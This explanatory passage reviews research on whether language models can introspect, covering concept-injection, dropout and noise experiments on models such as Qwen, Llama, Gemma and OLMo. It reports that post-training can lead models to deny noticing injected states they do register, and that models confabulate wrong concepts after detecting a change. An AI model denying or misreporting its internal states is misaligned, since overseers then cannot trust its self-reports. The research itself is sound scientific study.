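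What a user types also can't be derived from the training data. If the user picks one of the 50 words at random and types it, the uncertainty about the word given the data and noise is again 5.6 bits, and any chatbot can repeat the word. Chatbots also report such facts whenever they repeat a user's name or summarise a new document. Reporting something that can't be derived from training data is therefore easy and isn't evidence of introspection.

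Unlike a typed word, an injected word appears nowhere in the text. Lindsey's experiment tests introspection because it requires that the model's report not rely on visible text, and this requirement can be stated without mentioning training data.

Lindsey's wording of the internality criterion covers only the model's own output, not the prompt. If a user writes three paragraphs about bread and then asks the model what is on its mind, the answer "bread" may be true and may come from an internal state, but anyone who had read the prompt could have guessed it. His experiment avoids this problem by using the same prompt with and without the injection, so the prompt cannot explain a difference between the replies. The criterion should also cover the prompt, as Aoki and colleagues' definition of strict privileged access does by giving the observer both the input and output texts.

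Lederman and Mahowald tested whether odd text alone could trigger a report. In Lindsey's prompt, the model replies "Ok" to the set-up before the question is asked. Lederman and Mahowald replaced this "Ok" with a concept word such as "Bread", which the model then seemed to have said for no reason. Without an injection, neither of the two models they tested ever claimed to detect a thought, so it is unlikely that the models' reports in other trials were reactions to strange text.

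### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 injected concepts. Among coherent replies, Qwen claimed to detect an injection up to 53.9% of the time and Llama up to 31.7%, depending on the layer. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model gave a false alarm in trials without an injection, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

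When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partly identified the injected concept, one would expect their mistakes to be related to it, such as "trombone" for "trumpet". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened but can't identify what it is, and then make up the content. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices.

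When the models named the right concept, the injection itself may have made them produce the word, as in the example of "love". Three results from Qwen support this. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, but the correct ones came later, after about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35. When the researchers stopped injecting before the reply began, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often for later layers. Replacing "Ok" with the concept word also helped Qwen more with naming the concept than with detecting an injection.

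So only the detection half of a successful report has a strong case for meeting the fourth criterion. Lindsey seems to agree, since he writes that it is unsurprising for a model to talk about a concept once it has noticed the injection. His success rate of about 20% counts only reports that both detect the injection and identify the concept, so Opus may have noticed that something was wrong more often than that.

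#### What the "yes" is about

Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen and Llama a conversation between a researcher and a different model, and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that other model. Qwen and Llama had no evidence either way, but they often said "yes" when Lederman and Mahowald injected a vector into them. At many layers, they did so as often as when the question was about themselves.

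These answers depend causally on the model's internal state, but they do not describe it. If a disturbance makes the model affirm claims about injections in general, its "yes" about itself may be true only by luck. The grounding criterion is hard to apply here because the report would have changed if the state had been different, as Lindsey requires, but reports about someone else change in the same way.

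At some layers, mostly early ones, the models said "yes" much more often when asked about themselves than when asked about another model. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence of direct access. They later noticed that the prompt about another model was much longer, and that long prompts about Qwen itself also produced few detections. With a short prompt about another model, "yes" answers became far more common, though often still less so than for questions about Qwen itself. Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in their earlier interpretation.

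They found that the effect is more than a readiness to affirm anything. At one of the better settings, injections led Qwen to say in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates are worrying, but they are lower than the rate at which Qwen correctly reported an injection at that setting.

#### How the detection works

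In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, looked for the parts of a network that produce these reports. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B and broke its activations down into features, units that each respond to something fairly specific. They found a two-stage process in which many earlier features, each responding to its own range of injected vectors, suppress later features called gates, which push the model towards answering "No" by default. When the researchers reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To test whether the model could name the concept, they made it begin its reply by affirming a thought, and here the reset lowered the success rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This agrees with the finding that detecting and naming are largely separate.

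The study also addresses a worry that Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. An intervention may cause both a state and a true report of it, without the state causing the report. For example, a vector for bread might happen to point partly in a direction that favours "yes". If this alone explained the reports, reversing the vector should favour "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well, injected the difference between their vectors, and then injected the reverse. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of the pairs, so a single direction favouring "yes" cannot explain all of its reports.

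Researchers disagree about whether such a process is introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel would call it an alarm, which responds to a disturbance without representing it. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) accept Lindsey's criteria and argue that detecting an anomaly counts, as long as the injected change causes the report internally and the model does more than turn that change directly into an answer. Lindsey's wording supports them, because he allows the metacognitive representation to capture only one property of a thought, such as its being unusual in the context. A definition that required the model to represent the thought itself would exclude most of the detections by Qwen and Llama.

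#### What training contributes

Training can give a model the ability to report an injected thought, even though it cannot supply the thought's content. The base version of Gemma, which has only been pretrained, reported detecting a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. In OLMo, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, accurate detection did not appear after fine-tuning on good replies alone. It first appeared after the model was trained on pairs of replies to favour the better one.

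Post-training can also hide the ability. Chatbots learn to deny having thoughts, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this also made them deny noticing injected concepts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a small trained vector to the activations in every trial raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train the vector, with no false alarms. A model that answers "no" may therefore have information about the injection but have learned to deny it. Lindsey's criteria apply only to what a model says, so failing his test is weak evidence that the model lacks access to its internal states.

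### Disturbances that carry no meaning

The problem with the word "love" arises because a concept vector makes certain words more likely. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using disturbances that have no meaning. Dropout sets a random share p of the numbers in an activation to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so the average stays the same. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every number. The researchers disturbed a model's activations on one sentence and asked it a multiple-choice question about the disturbance, without letting it write anything first.

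All eight models, which had between 8 and 36 billion weights, could tell which of two sentences had been disturbed with dropout or noise. When the disturbance was strong enough, each model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. When asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed, no model said "yes" for more than 12.6% of undisturbed sentences. At the strongest setting that left a model able to answer simple questions, most models said "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. The disturbances did not make the models pick the disturbed sentence when asked other questions, or say "yes" to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French.

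Naming the disturbance was harder. Only two models, both from the Qwen family, became more accurate as either disturbance grew stronger. Even then, accuracy depended heavily on the labels. With the labels "dropout" and "noise", Qwen3-32B nearly always said "dropout" and recognised the strongest noise only 14.5% of the time. With "masking" and "jitter", it recognised noise up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "X" and "Y", produced the same pattern, so the result probably depends partly on what the words mean.

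To answer correctly, the model must have learned from its training text what dropout is, but it can't have learned there that someone would apply dropout to this sentence. The word "alone" in the definition by Binder and colleagues allows the answer to depend partly on training data. Fornasiere and colleagues think it is easy to see how the information gets into the activations, since a simple classifier should be able to separate dropout from noise. They are puzzled by how the model connects the difference to the right word when, as far as its documentation shows, neither was applied to it during training.

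#### Locating a disturbance

Asking where a disturbance occurred also avoids a bias towards "yes". Zou and colleagues injected a concept vector at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked the model to name the position. They looked only at the first token of the answer, so that the model could not read its own output. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights named the right position between 44% and 66% of the time, averaged over six sets of labels, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers used the concepts that each model located best, so these rates are higher than they would be for concepts in general.

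They also found that some parts of the network influence whether a model reports a position, while others influence which position it reports. When they restored the first group to its undisturbed state, the model tended to answer "none", even though the second group still carried information about the position. Evidently, the model does not just translate the disturbance directly into an answer.

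In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked how much a model needs to know about itself to report a planted state. They disturbed OLMo 3 32B's processing of one of nine sentences, then compared the model's answer with that of a linear classifier trained to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activations.

| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
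|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The early version had the information in its activations but could not report it. Before any training, with random weights, a classifier could find the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time. A disturbance evidently leaves traces that spread through the network and are easy to read, and a model can learn to report these without any general ability to inspect its own computation. Rubin and colleagues add that the model may not use the same traces as the classifier.

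The disturbance was also very large, at four times the typical size of the activations, and the result depended on the layer where it was injected. When it was injected at layer 6 rather than layer 0, the finished model was right only 37.7% of the time, and the classifier 83.1%. Models don't encounter such disturbances in ordinary use, so success with them is weak evidence that a model can report states that arise naturally, such as its uncertainty about an answer.

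The definition based on the amount of computation also leads to a different verdict on the OLMo result. The classifier needs only 25 of the model's 64 layers and then about 46,000 multiplications (9 sentences × 5,120 numbers), which is negligible compared with the remaining 39 layers. If an outsider may read the activations and the computation used to train the classifier does not count, the classifier is more accurate than the model and uses less computation, so the model's answer is not introspection. An outsider who has only the text can only guess, because the nine sentences look the same whichever one the researchers disturb.
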